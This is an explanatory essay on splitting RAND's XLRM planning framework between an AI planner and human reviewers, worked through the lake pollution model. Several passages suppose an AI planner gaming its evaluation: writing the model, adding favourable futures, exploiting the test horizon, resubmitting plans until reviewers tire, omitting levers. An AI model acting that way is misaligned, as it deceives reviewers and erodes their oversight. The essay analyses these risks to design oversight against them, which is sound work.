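# Dividing the XLRM framework between AI planners and human reviewers

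## The four elements and the proposal to divide them

XLRM is a checklist from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, for setting up a planning problem. It sorts whatever bears on a decision into exogenous uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R) and performance metrics (M). Analysts use it mainly for long-range public decisions, such as how a region will get its water or how fast to cut carbon emissions, where computer models exist but nobody can trust their forecasts. One way to use AI in this kind of planning is to divide the four elements between AI systems and people. AI systems would propose the levers, which are the actions a government or company could take. People would set the metrics and the range of conditions under which every proposal is tested.

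The idea depends on a view of planning in which people trust a plan because it has held up under many tests rather than because it follows from a good forecast.

### Planning without a forecast

In most quantitative policy analysis, analysts assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then work out which action does best in that future. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and do not object to it when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, the parties tend either to argue about the projections instead of the solutions, or to settle on one projection and adopt a plan that fails once events differ from it.

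One of their cases shows how much a single assumption can change a result. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if the guarantee would cost taxpayers money or save it. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost money. Both had assumed that after a large attack a future Congress would pay nothing to property owners without insurance. The RAND team could not predict what a future Congress would do either, so it varied the payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other parameters, and ran its model thousands of times. The guarantee saved money over a very wide range of assumptions. The two agencies would have reached the opposite answer if they had picked almost any figure other than zero.

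Planners call such a situation deeply uncertain. Under the usual definition, from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to attach to the model's variables, or the value to place on the possible outcomes. An insurer pricing car insurance faces ordinary uncertainty, because it can estimate the probability of an accident from past claims. Planners have no comparable record for estimating what future Congresses will do.

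The part about values is easy to miss, and the shorter definition in the 2013 brief mentions only models and likelihoods. But two people who agree on every fact about a lake may still disagree about how much income to give up for a clean one, and more data will not settle that disagreement.

Robust decision making (RDM) is RAND's method for these cases. Analysts take a plan, run it through a model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, find out where it fails, and try to fix it. They look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across the whole range of futures, even if some other plan would beat it in any one of them.

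The method has five steps, which can be illustrated by the experience of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. The agency wrote a long-range plan in 2005 without considering climate change, and two years later RAND helped the agency revisit it.

1. *Frame the decision.* The parties fill in the four XLRM elements: what they want, what they could do, what they do not know, and what model connects these.
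2. *Run the plan through many futures.* RAND ran the 2005 plan through 200 of them. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, shortages included, came out at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120.
3. *Find what the failures have in common.* Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: a drop in rainfall of 10 percent or more, a drop of 3 percent or more in the share of rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imported water.
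4. *Weigh the plans against one another.* The agency had to trade the difficulty of doing more now against the number of futures in which it would later be in trouble.
5. *Devise better plans and go round again.* Keeping the same early actions but checking supply against demand every five years, with corrections if the gap grew, cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water brought them down to 25.

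The last two steps overlapped in practice, as they often do. The agency adopted the version with 25 failures, so "robust" meant that the managers had seen where the remaining failures were and had accepted them, not that the version was safe everywhere.

RDM is not the standard response to deep uncertainty, even in fields that suit it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports that the most common approach in the economic modelling of climate change is still sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes a model, a scenario or a parameter and checks whether the result still holds. Robust methods are also used in this field. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) samples across climate-economy models with different structures, without needing a probability for any of them.

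### What the letters stand for

A **policy lever** (L) is an action the decision makers could take. A *plan* is a particular choice and setting of levers, and it can include rules for changing them later, like the water agency's check every five years.

An **exogenous uncertainty** (X) is a factor that affects the outcome but that analysts assume the decision makers do not control. A *future* is one setting of all these factors.

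The **relationships** (R) are the model, usually a computer simulation, that turns levers and uncertainties into outcomes.

A **performance metric** (M) is a measured outcome the parties use to judge plans. The *frame* is all four elements as they stand when the tests are run.

Lempert and colleagues describe XLRM in their 2003 book as a bookkeeping device for drawing information out of people and keeping it in order. The checklist has no rule about who fills in which box, and people add to it as they work. In the book's demonstration, which concerns global economic growth and the environment, the list of factors shows in italics the entries that the team added after the work had begun.

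### The lake problem

A small pollution model illustrates the four elements. Farms and industry in a lakeside town bring in money but also release phosphorus into the water. The lake can clear some of it naturally, but past a certain point the lake turns eutrophic, algae bloom, and the town loses its fishing and tourism. Stephen Carpenter and two colleagues developed the model in 1999, and it has since become a standard test case for planning methods. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, use it to represent a wide class of problems with a tipping point, including the collapse of fisheries and abrupt climate change.

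One equation carries the pollution from each year to the next:

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − b·X(t) + inflow(t)

Next year's pollution equals this year's pollution, plus what the town emits, what the lake bed releases, and what arrives naturally, minus what the lake removes. Phosphorus settles into the sediment, which releases it again as the water gets dirtier. The exponent q sets how sharply that release rises as pollution increases. The removal rate b is the share of the pollution that the lake removes each year.

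X(t) here is the level of pollution in the lake in year t. It is unrelated to the X in XLRM, although the two literatures happen to use the same letter.

The parts of the model sort into the four elements as follows.

| Element | In the lake problem |
|---|---|
| Exogenous uncertainties (X) | The removal rate b, the exponent q, and the natural inflow |
| Policy levers (L) | The town's yearly emissions a(t) |
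| Relationships (R) | The equation |
| Performance metrics (M) | The town's income and the health of the lake |

Each row leaves out some choices. For example, a plan may be a fixed schedule of emissions, or a rule that sets each year's emissions based on the pollution measured the year before. EMA Workbench, an open-source Python package for this kind of analysis, includes both versions in its *lake models*.

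The natural inflow varies at random from year to year. This is ordinary uncertainty if the town knows the odds and deep uncertainty if it doesn't. Singh and colleagues represented the deep uncertainty with nine probability distributions, combining average inflows of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 with three degrees of spread. They drew 10,000 inflow histories from each distribution, 90,000 in all.

The metrics express what the town should care about, and they vary from one version of the problem to another. Singh and colleagues subtract pollution damage from the town's income. The EMA Workbench code does not, but it reports the highest pollution level, the share of time the lake stays below its threshold, and how often the town makes large changes to its emissions.

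Some items do not fit neatly into any row. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), who used a language model to help write out the lake problem from a verbal description, list the discount factor among the deep uncertainties. The discount factor sets how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. It is a judgement about present and future townspeople rather than a measurable fact about the lake, so it would fit equally well under M. Whether an item belongs under X or L also depends on who is deciding. Pei and colleagues modelled the lake from the government's side, which made the decisions of householders and factory owners outside inputs, but for a factory owner the factory's emissions are a lever.

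### Where the lake collapses

The threshold is the pollution level at which recycling from the sediment exactly equals natural removal. With the usual values, q = 2 and b = 0.42, this means solving

x² / (1 + x²) = 0.42x

One solution is x = 0, the clean lake. Dividing both sides by x and rearranging leaves 0.42x² − x + 0.42 = 0, which has two roots, x ≈ 0.545 and x ≈ 1.836. The lower root is the threshold. (Singh and colleagues round it to 0.5.)

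If all inflow stops, both natural and human, a lake with b = 0.42 clears when its pollution is below 0.545, because removal outpaces recycling. Above that level, recycling exceeds removal, and pollution rises to 1.836 and stays there. Modellers therefore call this lake irreversible, because even zero emissions will not bring it back once it has tipped. In a real year some phosphorus always arrives, so the true point of no return is lower, at about 0.45 with a steady natural inflow of 0.02.

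An example, calculated from the equation and not taken from any study, shows what testing over many futures adds. Each of three plans keeps the town's annual emissions constant for a century. The lake starts clean, q is 2, the natural inflow is 0.02, and the removal rate is 0.38, 0.42 or 0.46. Income is the EMA Workbench measure, 0.4 times emissions with a discount factor of 0.98. The lake "collapses" if its pollution passes the threshold for that removal rate within the century.

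| Yearly emissions | Income | b = 0.38 | b = 0.42 | b = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | collapses | holds | holds |
| 0.03 | 0.52 | collapses | collapses | holds |

A town that forecasts a removal rate of b = 0.42 will choose emissions of 0.02. This gives it twice the income of the cautious plan and a healthy lake, unless the rate is really 0.38, in which case the lake becomes permanently polluted. Monitoring the water may give little warning. With emissions of 0.03 and b = 0.42, pollution in year 30 is 0.26, less than half the threshold, and has been rising by only a few thousandths a year for more than a decade, yet it passes the threshold in year 53.

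Singh and colleagues ran a much larger version of the exercise. They optimised a plan on the assumption of perfect foresight, then tested it on 10,000 random inflow histories. It scored 11 percent on reliability, which measures how dependably the lake stays below its threshold. A plan they optimised with the randomness taken into account scored 98 percent. All 10,000 histories came from one known distribution, so the first plan failed under ordinary uncertainty, even with no deep uncertainty involved.

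### Separate systems for proposing, judging and acting

Nothing described so far requires AI. The argument for giving one of the four elements to an AI system draws on separate thinking about how to use very capable systems without handing them control.

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single agent has its own goals, makes its own plans, possibly in a form nobody can read, and carries them out. People then have to control something that may be working against them. Drexler's alternative, the *open agency*, resembles an organisation more than a person. People supply goals as prompts, along with limits such as a budget. Several different generative models each produce proposals, most of which are discarded. Other systems, independent of these models, compare and criticise the proposals and help people choose.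 Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and money, while further systems monitor the results and use them to inform revisions.

The claimed benefit is fault tolerance. A plan has to be written clearly enough for other systems to act on, so people can inspect it too. Drexler suggests that they treat a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. If one proposer is biased or careless, its output is only one of several proposals. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, calls the same approach "agency architectures" and compares it to the way institutions already run large projects, through authority, delegation, accountability and review.

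Drexler says that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. The same large AI model could in principle fill every role. That keeps the idea practical, but it also means that separating the roles on a chart does not produce independent judgement. If one AI model writes the plans and a copy of it reviews them, the copy is likely to have the same blind spots.

Part of the argument is also out of date. Drexler relied on the observation that language models generate text and do not pursue goals, though he acknowledged that agents built on them are different. Such agents are now in everyday use, so the technology itself no longer separates proposing from acting. That separation has to come from limits on what each system is permitted to do.

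### The design, and what it leaves open

XLRM supplies a precise account of what people hand over and what they keep, which the open agency lacks. In the combined design, human reviewers, the people with authority over the frame, write down the metrics and the range of each exogenous uncertainty. An AI planner receives these and proposes plans, but does not approve them or carry them out. A simulation runs each plan through many futures drawn from the reviewers' ranges and reports how it did on the reviewers' metrics. The reviewers then approve a plan, reject it or ask for more plans.

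In the lake problem, the townspeople would say that they care about income and keeping the lake below its threshold, and that they want plans tested for removal rates from 0.38 to 0.46. The AI planner would then propose emission schedules, or something a committee might not have thought of, such as cutting emissions early and relaxing the cuts only after the lake has stayed clean for several years.

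The division is attractive because finding good levers takes invention and a great deal of search, and simulating a bad idea takes no more effort than simulating a good one. The metrics reflect what people value, and the ranges reflect how much bad luck they want to be ready for. A town would not want a machine to decide either. RAND's original method already shares the work between people and computers, but divides it differently. No published study has tested the present division from end to end, so the evidence covers only its parts.

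The proposed division assigns L to the AI planner and assigns M and the ranges of X to people, but it leaves three things unassigned.

The most obvious is R. If the recycling term is deleted from the equation behind the table of three plans, with the metrics and ranges unchanged, pollution under the highest emissions levels off at about 0.13 or lower. Every cell then reads "holds", and the town chooses the most polluting plan, believing it acceptable. Whoever writes the model can therefore reverse the verdict, and if the AI planner writes it, the planner is helping to judge its own plans. Lempert and colleagues grouped the model with the unknowns in their 2003 book, where a future state of the world is a choice of Rs and Xs together. A town that controls only the ranges therefore leaves part of its uncertainty in the hands of whoever writes the equation.

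The choice of plan also depends on the robustness criterion, the rule for judging a plan by its results over many futures. With the same metrics, ranges and model, the town emits 0.01 if the rule is that the lake must survive in every future, and 0.02 if the rule is to take the highest income among plans that keep the lake alive in at least half the futures.

The proposal also lacks an approval rule. The rule needs to cover who votes, how large a majority a plan needs, and what happens when no plan passes. It should also specify whether the AI planner may keep submitting variations until one passes, since a committee that rejects nineteen plans may accept the twentieth only out of fatigue. For a lake that cannot recover, the town also needs to know what policy applies until the reviewers agree. If emissions continue at their present level during that time, the town is in effect following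 a plan that nobody has tested.

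## Deciding which elements people must fix

A town must settle six things before it can judge a plan for its lake: the four XLRM elements, the robustness criterion and the approval rule. Writing the lake equation is technical work, but whoever does it can reverse the verdict. Asking four questions about each item is therefore a better guide to dividing the work than having people decide what matters and machines do everything technical.

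1. *Values.* Would two people who agreed on every fact still want different settings? If so, the people who will live with the result have the best claim to choose.
2. *Knowledge.* Who knows most about the item: the reviewers, outside specialists or the AI planner?
3. *Detection.* If the setting were wrong, would it go unnoticed in the stress test?
4. *Gain.* Could the AI planner make its own plans look better by choosing the setting?

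If developers reward the planner whenever reviewers approve a plan, training will favour anything that raises the approval rate. An easier test raises it just as well as a better plan does, so the planner can gain from an easier test without having a hidden motive.

### The tests applied to the lake

Levers differ from the other elements because the stress test examines them. If the AI planner proposes emissions of 0.03, the simulation shows the lake collapsing at two of the three removal rates, and the proposal wastes only a little computing time. Reviewers can see this failure without trusting the planner. They have less protection against a lever that the planner leaves out. Paying farmers to plant strips of vegetation along the streams might work better than any emissions schedule, but if the planner never mentions it, the results won't show that it is missing. Values also matter, since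 a town may refuse to seize a farm however well that option scores.

Setting an uncertainty range takes two kinds of judgement. A hydrologist, or an AI system trained on the hydrology, will know better than a committee which removal rates are plausible. But the people who would suffer from bad luck should decide how much of it to prepare for. A mistake in the range is hard to see in the results. In the earlier comparison of three plans, the plan with emissions of 0.02 fails only when the removal rate is 0.38. If the planner sets the range and starts it at 0.42, that plan passes every test.

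The model raises fewer questions of value. The rate at which phosphorus leaves the sediment doesn't depend on what the town wants, and specialists know more about it than the reviewers do. It is sensible for a separate modeller, human or AI, to write the equation. The AI planner would otherwise be a good candidate, but a planner that writes the model can make its own plans appear to succeed, and a test that uses the model cannot expose an error in it, as the deleted recycling term showed. The reviewers then approve the model on the advice of someone independent of the planner.

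Metrics depend on values almost by definition. If nobody lists the health of the lake as a metric, the simulation reports only income, and emissions of 0.03 rank highest. People may know what they care about but struggle to express it as a formula. Whether AI systems write better formulas is a separate, empirical question.

The robustness criterion reflects how cautious the town wants to be. Specialists can explain what each criterion implies, but they cannot determine how much caution is right. A planner that chose the criterion after seeing the results could choose one that its plan happens to satisfy.

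The approval rule is outside the simulation, so no run could show that the rule is bad. Expertise can't settle whether the fishing families should have a veto. The planner also has more to gain from setting this rule than any other element, since a low enough required majority or unlimited resubmissions could get a weak plan approved.

The table sets out these judgements. They come from working through the lake problem, and no experiment has tested them.

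| Item | Rests on values? | Who knows most? | Would a wrong setting go unnoticed? | Could the planner gain? | What the AI planner may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers (L) | Sometimes | Often the AI planner | A bad lever, no; a missing lever, yes | Mainly by leaving levers out | Propose and add |
| Uncertainties (X) | Yes, for the width of the ranges | Specialists and AI systems | Yes | Yes | Propose additions |
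| Relationships (R) | A little | Specialists and AI systems | Yes | Yes | Report suspected errors |
| Metrics (M) | Yes | The reviewers | Yes | Yes | Propose additions |
| Robustness criterion | Yes | The reviewers, once someone has explained the options | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Approval rule | Yes | Nobody in particular | Yes | Yes, more than anywhere else | Nothing |

### Proposing, adding, removing, approving and fixing

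The last column makes sense only if control over an item can be divided between AI and people. That control consists of at least five separate rights. *Proposing* an entry means submitting it to others, who may reject it. *Adding* one means putting it into the test without asking, and *removing* one means taking it out. *Approving* means accepting or refusing what others propose. *Fixing* an entry means locking it so that nobody can change it until an agreed moment, such as the end of a round of testing.

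An AI planner that adds a poor lever wastes some computing time and some of the reviewers' attention. Removing a lever is riskier because it may hide the best option, and nobody will ever see a result for it. The planner can therefore be allowed to add levers but not to remove any, even one a reviewer suggested and the planner rates as hopeless.

Giving the planner the same freedom with uncertainties can make the test harder if a plan has to survive every future, but it can make the test easier if the criterion counts the share of futures survived. Suppose the town wants the highest income among plans that keep the lake alive in at least half the futures. With removal rates of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46, the lake survives emissions of 0.03 in one future out of three, so the town picks 0.02. The planner then adds a fourth removal rate, 0.50. The lake equation shows that the lake survives emissions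 of 0.03 in that future too. That makes two futures out of four, so the town picks 0.03. The planner has changed the town's choice by adding one favorable future, without deleting any or saying anything false about the lake. If the reviewers had to approve each addition, they would at least have a chance to ask why it was there.

Extra metrics can do similar damage when software combines them into one score. With equal weights, the health of the lake makes up half of the score if there are two metrics and a fifth if there are five. If the reviewers see each metric separately, an extra one only adds to their reading.

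Reviewers mostly have to decide when to fix each element. They need to fix the metrics, the ranges, the model and both rules before any plans arrive, because otherwise someone could adjust the test to suit a plan. They should leave the levers open during the search and fix them at the vote, so that the town carries out the plan it approved.

### People proposing, computers attacking

RAND's original method splits the work almost the other way round. People suggest the plans, and computers search through combinations of assumptions for futures that break them. (Analysts have sometimes used optimisation to produce the first plans as well.)

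David Robalino and Robert Lempert published an early study of this kind in 2000, and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) still uses it as the worked example. In standard economics, the ideal way to cut greenhouse gas emissions includes an economy-wide carbon price. Many governments also subsidise clean technology, which is popular with voters but has a mixed record. Robalino and Lempert asked when subsidies are worth adding to a carbon price.

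The researchers compared four strategies: no action, a carbon tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together. The tax and the subsidy each had rules for how they would change. The tax rose every year, but never faster than the observed social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more tonne of emissions. If the world economy fell into recession, the tax returned to its starting level. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology had a large enough market share, or if it failed to reach a minimum share after a certain number of years. The researchers chose the numbers in these rules to maximize economic output in a single average future.

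Their model simulated many producers, each choosing among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. Producers had imperfect information about cost and performance, and learned more by using a technology or by asking others who had. A technology's cost could also fall as more producers adopted it. Early adoption could therefore lead to more adoption, or adoption could stall while producers waited for others to go first.

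The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the researchers took a plausible range for each from published estimates. They also required the model to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and did not let new technologies spread faster than any had in the past. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate answers by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, then searched for the most varied collection of futures that met these conditions. It produced 1,611 futures, whose emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten even though all of them matched the same history.

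Robalino and Lempert ran all four strategies through all 1,611 futures, recording emissions and the present value of world output. They compared strategies by regret, meaning how far a strategy fell short of the best one in the same future. The two strategies with a tax consistently beat the two without.

Choosing between the tax alone and the combination took more work. Of the 30 inputs, five correlated most strongly with mid-century emissions. Four of them concerned obstacles to adoption: how fast costs fell with scale, how quickly producers learned from one another, how much they disliked risk, and how they weighed price against performance. The fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were both small, and the combination did best otherwise. Choosing the combination when the tax alone was better led to fairly little regret, while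 choosing the tax alone in the other cases led to a good deal.

This conclusion was based on a close look at only a few of the inputs, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search the others for futures that would overturn it. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counter-example.

Such a search can only find failures that the model can produce, so it doesn't protect against a bad model. But it does fill a gap in the newer design, where the AI planner writes the plans and nobody has the job of looking for failures beyond testing the plans against the futures on the reviewers' list. A second AI system could do that job, provided its developers reward it for finding failures.

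The roles have reversed because computers can now propose policies. In 2000 a computer could sort through thousands of futures but could not invent a subsidy scheme, so under the knowledge test people supplied the levers. Language models can now draft dozens of such schemes, which changes the result of the knowledge test but not whose values should count.

### Letting an algorithm set the levers

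Analysts began automating part of the work on levers well before language models could write plans. *Using Many-Objective Optimization and Robust Decision Making* describes a practical weakness of RDM. Planners must supply their own candidate plan, and if it is far from robust, they may have to revise it several times. Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues (2013), in *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, addressed this by combining RDM with an algorithm that generates the plans.

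The algorithm starts with a batch of plans, simulates them, keeps those that no other plan beats, and makes new plans by combining and altering them. One plan beats another if it does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. At the end, the analysts have a set of plans in which switching from one to another to improve one metric worsens at least one other metric.

In the procedure that Singh and colleagues set out, people remain involved throughout. Analysts first collect objectives, possible actions and uncertainties through surveys or interviews, then write several versions of the problem. The algorithm finds the trade-offs, and participants decide what minimum performance they would accept only after seeing them. If few or no plans meet the minimum, participants can lower it, or go back and change the objectives or the levers. Singh and colleagues regard finding no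 robust plan at all as useful, because it may mean that the problem needs rewriting.

How people define the problem strongly affects what the search finds. In the water supply case that Kasprzyk and colleagues studied, accounting for robustness dramatically changed which version of the problem looked best. Singh and colleagues also mention an aircraft design study that used ten separate objectives and found two families of designs that had not been evident in earlier versions of the problem, which had combined the objectives.

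The futures used during the search also matter. In the original method, the algorithm searched for good plans in a single reference future, and analysts then tested those plans in other futures. A plan that did slightly worse in the reference future but well in nearly all the others might never be tested. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) tried a remedy on the lake problem in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*. They generated a large number of futures, kept those in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range, picked a varied handful, and ran a separate search in each. The resulting plans were more robust and offered a wider variety of trade-offs than those from the reference future. Reviewers should give an AI planner the full ranges of the uncertain factors, not just their best guess.

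This precedent supports only part of the new design. An algorithm of this kind chooses values for levers that people have defined. It can try thousands of emissions schedules, but it cannot suggest dredging the phosphorus out of the lake bed, because it has no variable for dredging. A language model can suggest dredging, but that may require a change to the equation, so a planner with rights only over L can end up needing changes to R.

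### Ends for the public, means for the experts

Political theorists have long debated whether the public should choose society's aims and leave the means to people who know more. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a version of this division for democracies, in which citizens choose the aims and legislators, officials and experts work out how to reach them. Few citizens have time to study lake chemistry, but Christiano argues that they can still rule as equals because the experts work towards aims that every citizen had an equal say in choosing.

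In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) proposes replacing the experts with betting markets, in a system called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might start from GDP and add things like health, leisure and the environment. When someone proposes a policy, traders buy and sell two kinds of asset, both of which pay out in proportion to welfare as officials later measure it. Trades in one kind count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other count only if it does not. The difference between the two prices shows how much traders expect the policy to change welfare. If they clearly expect it to raise welfare, it becomes law.

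Hanson argues that democracies go wrong mainly by failing to use information that somebody already has, and that markets are good at collecting it. In one comparison he cites, betting markets beat major opinion polls on US presidential elections 451 times out of 596. In another, they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales six times out of eight. Putting experts in charge would be simpler, but Hanson points out in *Futarchy* that they might then serve their own interests, so the gain test applies to human experts too.

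In XLRM terms, futarchy has people fix the metrics and the approval rule and leaves the levers open. Market prices replace both the model and the uncertainty ranges. This works best when someone knows the answer. Under deep uncertainty nobody may know it, and a price that reflects average expectations can favour a plan with a small chance of making the lake collapse. Slow disasters are also hard to bet on, since traders might wait half a century for the lake to collapse before their bets are settled.

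Hanson expected people to try to get around the split. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* proposes safeguards such as independent agencies to measure welfare, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption, and courts that could strike down some changes to the definition of welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen has a more basic objection. He doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

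### Lindblom's objection

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had similarly argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that in practice people choose values and policies together, and that for complicated problems they have little alternative. In the textbook method, by contrast, as the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarises it, policymakers clarify their values, usually before they analyse any policies.

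People often cannot rank their values in the abstract, because how much they want of one thing depends on what they would have to give up to get it. A townsperson asked to weigh income against clean water may have no useful answer until somebody shows that cutting emissions from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the town's income from polluting and saves the lake if the removal rate is 0.38. The townsperson can then compare two plans, which is much easier.

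Lindblom also believed that people can often agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose (Social Science Works, *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*). A hotel owner who wants more tourists and a birdwatcher who wants fewer can both vote for emissions of 0.01. If the town makes them agree first on what the lake is for, it starts an avoidable quarrel.

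This is a serious objection to fixing M before anyone has seen a plan, and Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's critique of the textbook method has held up well. But Lindblom's own remedy, taking small steps and correcting mistakes along the way, suits the lake poorly, because mistakes may be impossible to correct once the lake has tipped.

One reply is that the reviewers can fix the list of metrics without ranking them in advance. The simulation can report each metric separately, so that the hotel owner and the birdwatcher can each look at the one they care about. The reviewers can then decide how much of one metric to trade for another when they see what the plans offer. Participants in the multi-objective method do roughly this.

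RAND's recent work also has people move back and forth between ends and means. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) calls for experts and the public to produce robust solutions together, through deliberation and analysis. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025) says the expert's job is to help find policies that turn out well whatever happens, rather than to predict what will happen. The public then helps choose the means, and the analysis helps people work out what they want. Lempert describes how advice ought to work but doesn't show that it works this way.

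Values also enter the technical work, which makes the division harder. *On elephants and octopuses*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, treats scientific advice as inherently value-laden. It disputes the view that advisers need not integrate their different perspectives and should leave the normative decisions to policymakers. Advisers could follow the public's stated values, but *Managing Values in Science* argues that scientists who systematically align their judgements with values the public has already endorsed become less able to help the public revise those values.

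The same could happen with an AI planner that works only to the listed metrics. It might find that every profitable plan sends dirty water to a village downstream, but have no way to raise the problem because no metric covers the village. This is the main reason to let the planner propose metrics and let the reviewers decide whether to accept them.

Reviewers will sometimes change their minds about the metrics after seeing the plans, and they should be able to. Fixing the metrics for one round at a time allows for this. Between rounds, reviewers can revise the metrics and have every plan simulated again, including the ones they rejected. But the AI planner can influence these revisions through the plans it writes, even though it can't change the metrics directly. Reviewers should therefore see the old results next to the new ones, so they know before voting whether a plan passes only under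 the revised metrics.

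## Setting the metrics and the rule for judging plans

Before reviewers can set the metrics for a round, they have to turn what they care about into numbers that a simulation can calculate. They also need a rule for using those numbers to judge a plan that does well in some futures and badly in others. This work has five steps.

1. *List the objectives.* Each reviewer writes down, alone, everything a good outcome would include.
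2. *Separate ends from means.* The reviewers keep what they want for its own sake and set aside what they want only because of what it leads to.
3. *Choose a measure for each end.* "A healthy lake" might become the share of years in which pollution stays below the threshold.
4. *Set thresholds.* On some measures there is a level below which the reviewers would refuse a plan however well it did elsewhere.
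5. *Choose the robustness criterion.* The reviewers decide how cautious to be across futures.

### Ends, means and measures

In decision analysis, a *fundamental objective* is something a person wants for its own sake, and a *means objective* is something they want because it helps them get something else. The same objective can be either, depending on the person. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of education. Someone who takes courses only to get a raise treats "increase my knowledge" as a means to "increase my salary", while someone who enjoys knowing things treats it as a fundamental objective.

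Reviewers can sort their list by asking why each item matters until they reach something that matters for its own sake. For example, strips of vegetation along the streams matter because they keep phosphorus out of the lake, and phosphorus matters because it feeds algae, which ruin the fishing. An angler would stop there, but a birdwatcher might say that the lake matters whether or not anyone fishes in it.

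If "more farms with planted strips" stays on the list of metrics, a plan scores points for planting strips even where dredging would clean the lake better. The reviewers have then chosen a lever while believing they were choosing a metric. They have also counted the benefit to the lake twice, once directly and once through the strips. Means objectives like this one still help people think of alternatives, as Bond and colleagues point out, so reviewers can give them to the AI planner as suggestions for levers.

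A measure can fail even when the objective behind it is right. Suppose the town measures the lake's health by the share of years below the threshold, and accepts any plan that scores at least 90 percent over a century. With a removal rate of 0.42 and a natural inflow of 0.02, a planner could propose emissions of 0.026 for ninety years and 0.1 for the last ten. Under the lake equation, pollution crosses the threshold in year 95, so the plan scores 94 percent and is accepted. It earns about 10 percent more than emissions of 0.026 throughout, but leaves the next century with a polluted lake. Any planner that searches hard for income will find this trick, because nothing after year 100 counts. Reporting the final year's pollution level as a second measure reveals the problem.

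Thresholds are easier to defend when they have a basis independent of the plans. In this lake, pollution above about 0.45 keeps rising even if the town stops emitting, so a limit on final-year pollution should be well below that. The reviewers have to choose the minimum income the town can live on, because there is no similar physical basis for it. If no plan meets that minimum, they can reconsider it between rounds.

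### What a missing metric costs

The damage is greater when nobody lists the lake among the metrics at all. Suppose the removal rate and natural inflow are the same, and the town can emit at most 0.1 a year. The alternative is to emit 0.026 a year, roughly the most the lake can absorb indefinitely under these conditions.

| Yearly emissions | Income over a century | Pollution in year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | What happens to the lake |
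|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | Levels off at about 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 | Passes the threshold of 0.545 in year 7 |

The higher emissions produce 3.8 times as much income as the lower emissions, so they would be chosen if income were the only metric. Year 5 is the last year in which stopping all emissions would save the lake. The income figures don't show this deadline, because income in this version of the model depends only on emissions and is the same in year 7 as in year 6.

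*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about incomplete objectives. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes that objective.

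Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective left out is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That need not leave the person worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives conditions under which they do not. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, the person's well-being eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine pursues it.

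Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best split is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers give the system only revenue and engagement to maximize, and the other two fall to zero, the system reaches about 7.1 on each of those two and a total of about 14. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first and then drops, so an early check would have missed the drop.

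The lake fits the first theorem closely. When income is the only metric listed, the planner chooses the highest emissions allowed, which make the lake as dirty as the town can make it. The second theorem fits less well, because there is a limit to how dirty a lake can get. Both theorems assume that the objective stays fixed and that nobody intervenes, whereas the reviewers can reject a plan.

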